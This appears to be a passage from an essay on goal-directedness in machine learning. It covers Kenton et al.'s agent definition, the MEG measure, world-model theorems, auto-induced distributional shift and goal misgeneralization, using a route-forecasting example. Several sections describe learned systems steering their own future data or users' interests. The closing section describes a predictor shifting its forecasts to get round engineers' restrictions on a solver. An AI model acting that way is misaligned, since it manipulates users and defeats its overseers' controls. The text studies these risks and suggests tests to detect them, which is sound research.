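*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that perfectly blocks a pipe does not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

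Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. If experimenters moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, and gave the mouse enough trials to learn this, an agent would start going left.

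The experimenters also have to check why the mouse changed its behaviour. They could put it in a random square whatever it chose. If its choices still changed when the cheese was moved, it wasn't making them in order to reach the cheese. A similar test separates goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, a mouse that wanted only cheese would stop responding to changes in the ice.

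A thermostat isn't an agent under this definition, although Flint counts a thermostat and its room as an optimizing system. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. The designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen reinforcement learning policy generally isn't an agent, but the policy together with its training process is.

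### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a goal. They compare its behaviour with model policies that pursue the goal at different levels of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision $d$, made after observing $s$, with a utility function $U$ that scores outcomes, the model policies are

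$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d,s]\bigr)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d',s]\bigr)}.$$

At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the policy picks the best option more reliably. If the observed policy is $\pi$ and there are $m$ options, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\log\pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\tfrac1m\right].$$

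MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. With several decisions, the terms for each are added together.

Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. The best-fitting model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always avoids it gets the same score, because a model with a negative $\beta$ predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a sign to the score would distinguish the two.

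The goal that best predicts a policy's behaviour can differ from the one it was optimized for. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent must reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. They widened the region from one square to three and computed the optimal policy for each size. The goal-directedness score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies did well, so success was weaker evidence of a goal. When they searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described it better.

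### What competence on many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a policy competent at enough goals must encode a predictive model of its environment. The theorem has conditions on both the environment and the agent:

- The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully, and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time.
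- The agent receives a goal as input and chooses its actions deterministically. Goals can be sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, with $n$ greater than 1, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

From such a policy, an experimenter can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

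$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps.

In the proof, an experimenter gives the agent either-or goals and infers from its choices which alternative is more likely to succeed. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time. The experimenter asks it to push ten times and make the door open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, and the robot's first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent robot picks "more than $k$" up to $k=6$ and "at most $k$" from $k=7$, so the experimenter can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time.

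Richens and colleagues also prove that the guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. For longer goals, they recovered a fairly accurate model of a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, even from agents that did well on average but failed some goals completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

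Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Where the boundary lies

Suppose a decision-focused predictor leads the solver to choose the cheaper of routes A and B on every trip. Whether the system counts as goal-directed on a behavioural measure depends on how much of the pipeline we include in it.

| Measure | Frozen predictor | Frozen predictor with solver | Both, with retraining |
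|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts when its outputs have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | Only if the solver or the features register the change | Yes, after enough new data |
| Score for the goal of low route cost (MacDermott and colleagues) | 0 if nothing uses the forecasts, 0.69 if the solver does | 0.69 | 0.69, and it can recover after a change |
| Must encode a model of the world (Richens and colleagues) | No | Not for a single trip | Not for a single trip |

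If engineers reverse the solver so that it picks the route with the highest predicted cost, a frozen regret-trained predictor still outputs (1, 100), and the van takes B. If they retrain it on regret with the reversed solver, it will learn to give A the higher forecast. An accuracy-trained predictor would still output (10, 12) after retraining, because the solver doesn't affect its loss. Kenton and colleagues' test therefore distinguishes the two predictors when training is included, whereas earlier definitions classified them the same way. Accuracy training also produces an agent in their sense, but its objective is accuracy, not low-cost routes.

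The frozen pair is an intermediate case. If route A closes and the company enters the closure into the solver, the pair switches routes. If roadworks double A's cost without changing the predictor's input features, the pair keeps choosing A until the company retrains the predictor.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar pair from reinforcement learning, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. In a detailed model of the system, these are two agents, because the critic's objective is accurate estimates and the actor's is a high estimate, but in a coarser model they are one agent seeking reward. A researcher who modelled only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence the reward.

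The choice of variables also affects MacDermott and colleagues' score. Suppose the two forecasts are different whole numbers from 1 to 10. Of the 90 possible pairs, 45 lead to each route. Any predictor that always leads to the cheaper route scores $\log(90/45)=0.69$ for the goal of low route cost, however accurate or distorted its forecasts are. For the goal "output exactly these forecasts", every deterministic predictor gets the maximum score of $\log 90$, about 4.5. MacDermott and colleagues warn about such cases, which are as uninformative as the bottle cap's behavioural objective.

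The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't cover the standard predictor, which receives no goal and contributes to a single decision. Competence on more trips would still limit how wrong the predicted costs could be, just as a second trip across the grid exposed errors that the first had hidden. If the company retrained the predictor for each trip, each version would need only the information for its own trip.

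None of these results shows that the predictor searches. A linear predictor, a stored table and a network that compares routes all score 0.69 if they lead to the same decisions. When retraining adapts the forecasts, gradient descent does the searching. Even a frozen system can adapt by following a fixed rule, like the one that switches levers when rewards stop. Low scores don't rule out search either, because the predictor may have no information about the change, or its later layers may override the search's result.

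### When forecasts change the outcome

So far, the forecasts have affected the van's route but not the roads' costs. Now suppose the company publishes them and other drivers respond. Publishing (1, 100) sends drivers to A and raises its cost from 10 to 15. Publishing (99, 100) leads many drivers to stay at home, and A's cost falls to 7. The two forecasts have the same regret in the standard setting because the solver chooses A in both cases, but when they are published, the second saves the company 8 compared with the first.

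A small change in the forecasts can affect the van's cost $c^\top w$ in two ways:

$$d(c^\top w)=c^\top dw+w^\top dc.$$

The $dw$ term is the effect of changing the decision, and the $dc$ term is the effect of changing the costs themselves. In the standard setting, $dc=0$, so a predictor can't gain by influencing costs, and when costs enter linearly, accurate forecasts of average costs lead to the best decision. When drivers respond, the predictor can gain by steering them, but ordinary training on recorded costs still treats $dc$ as zero, so it doesn't directly reward steering.

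*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether learners exploit this kind of influence. In one test, a predictor has no inputs and forecasts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero. Forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the variation in the other at the next step. If both normally have a variance of 1, forecasting zero for both gives an expected total squared error of 2. Always forecasting just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second gives about 1.25, because it adds about 0.25 to the expected error on the first number and removes the expected error of 1 on the second.

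Predictors trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never sacrificed accuracy on the current step to make later steps easier to predict. They often did when population-based training was added with large populations. This method runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss was the same, but the selection process favoured learners that had made their own future data easier to predict.

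A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so they wanted it to defect. Population-based training often produced agents that cooperated. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, also produced cooperation in three of five runs, without any outer selection process. An agent that usually repeats its last move rarely sees its current and previous moves differ, so its estimates don't separate the effects of the two.

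These learners could influence their futures without searching. The predictor output the same two numbers at every step until training changed them. In the main version of the second test, the policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users become more interested in the topics it shows them and leave if they dislike the articles. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit from their own past influence, largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but not in the recommender.

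One proposed way to remove a recommender's incentive to influence users is to reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may not work. If engineers fit the model to past clicks, the model will reflect how people change in response to recommendations, and the recommender's policy will adapt to that.

### Forecasts in games with opponents

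*Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts that influence other people's decisions but not the quantity being forecast. In the paper's example, a ranger predicts where elephants are and plans patrols accordingly. Poachers know where the elephants are and choose where to hunt after seeing the patrol plan, so the forecast affects their choice but not the elephants' locations.

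The paper proves that in some games a false forecast leads to a better outcome than a true one. Suppose a delivery company gains 1 if it uses the north road and 2 if its rival uses the south road, and the rival always copies the company's choice. A solver that takes the rival's choice as given will pick north, because north is better by 1 whatever the rival does. The rival follows, and the company gains 1. If a false forecast makes the south road look better, the solver picks south, the rival follows, and the company gains 2.

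The false forecast helps because the solver ignores how the rival will respond. A solver that accounted for the response would choose south if given the true forecast. The paper's experiments use solvers that do this, choosing the best patrol plan given the attacker's response. With such solvers, no false forecast can beat the truth if attackers break ties in the defender's favour. The gains in those experiments probably come from how the predictors handle uncertainty and which errors they make, as in ordinary decision-focused learning.

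Handina and colleagues compared accuracy training with a method that alternates between improving forecast accuracy and improving the defender's results. In a game based on tracking data from 15 elephants in Namibia's Etosha National Park, the alternating method raised the defender's average score substantially, from −0.83 to −0.17, while forecast error rose from 0.11 to 0.46. In a game about protecting Manhattan subway stations, the score rose from −13.6 to −12.6 and the error from 0.41 to 0.74. These results don't establish deliberate steering, though better scores with much less accurate forecasts might suggest it.

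### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent remains capable in new circumstances but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the first experimental demonstrations. In the best-known demonstration, an agent learned to play a platform game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often ignoring the coin.

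During training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predicted the same behaviour, so MacDermott and colleagues' measure could not have distinguished them. After the coin moved, the score for "get the coin" would fall while the score for "reach the end" would stay high. The measure can therefore reveal which goal generalized only when someone tests the agent in conditions where the two goals conflict. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) attributes such failures to training environments that lack variety or contain a proxy correlated with the intended goal.

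The frozen game-playing policy generally isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't adapt when its actions have new effects, yet it still runs skilfully to the wrong place. The experiment also doesn't show that the policy searches, since learned reactions to obstacles could get it to the end of an unfamiliar level.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts goal misgeneralization with capability misgeneralization, in which a policy becomes incompetent in new conditions. The predictor that fails after route A closes looks like a case of capability misgeneralization, because its forecast of 100 for B serves no recognizable goal. The case is less clear if the solver is included, because the predictor and solver together competently minimize the wrong objective.

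The same paper argues that better planning can make a wrong goal more harmful. If a planner's estimate of reward is biased, a more accurate model of how actions change the world helps it pursue the wrong outcome. A better solver can have the same effect. Suppose routes A and B are correctly forecast to cost 10 and 12, but a third route is forecast to cost 5 and actually costs 30. A crude solver that considers only A and B picks A, while an exact solver that considers all three picks the third.

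Planning can also help. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets for themselves and evaluate them with an estimator. It argues that the estimator can reject misgeneralized targets, and that more accurate feasibility estimates reduce both kinds of failure. This should work best for targets the agent can't reach, because an estimator of feasibility alone would probably accept a target that is reachable but unwanted.

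### Whether internal search matters for risk

Some systems can cause harm without internal search. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma because those patients had been treated more aggressively. Doctors who relied on the prediction to treat them less aggressively could have endangered them. A recommender can also shift its users' interests because selection favoured that effect, even if it doesn't represent their future interests or compare ways to change them. For people deciding whether to deploy such a system, tests of its effects matter more than whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer.

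Search is a concern because it could make a harmful tendency persist when circumstances change. Suppose that on every training trip the cheapest route was also the shortest, and a predictor learned to search for short routes and adjust its forecasts so that the solver chose them. On a new network where the short roads were expensive, its forecasts would still lead the solver to send vans down them. If engineers closed one of those roads and the predictor's inputs included the closure, it would find the next shortest route and adjust its forecasts again. A predictor that skewed its forecasts without searching might also cause bad choices on the new network, but it would be less likely to keep finding ways to get short routes chosen.

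The difference is one of degree, because a large set of learned reactions can also work in many new situations. In decision-focused pipelines, much of the competence also comes from the solver, so a predictor that does no internal search can still cause consistent, serious mistakes, especially if its errors favour the same kind of road everywhere.

An added danger of search inside the predictor is that its forecasts could change in response to the restrictions engineers placed on the solver. The earlier test, in which the predictor's inputs mark an open road as closed, could reveal this. If the forecasts shifted to keep the vans on short, expensive routes, that would be a reason to distrust the predictor, even before anyone knew whether search or learned rules produced them.
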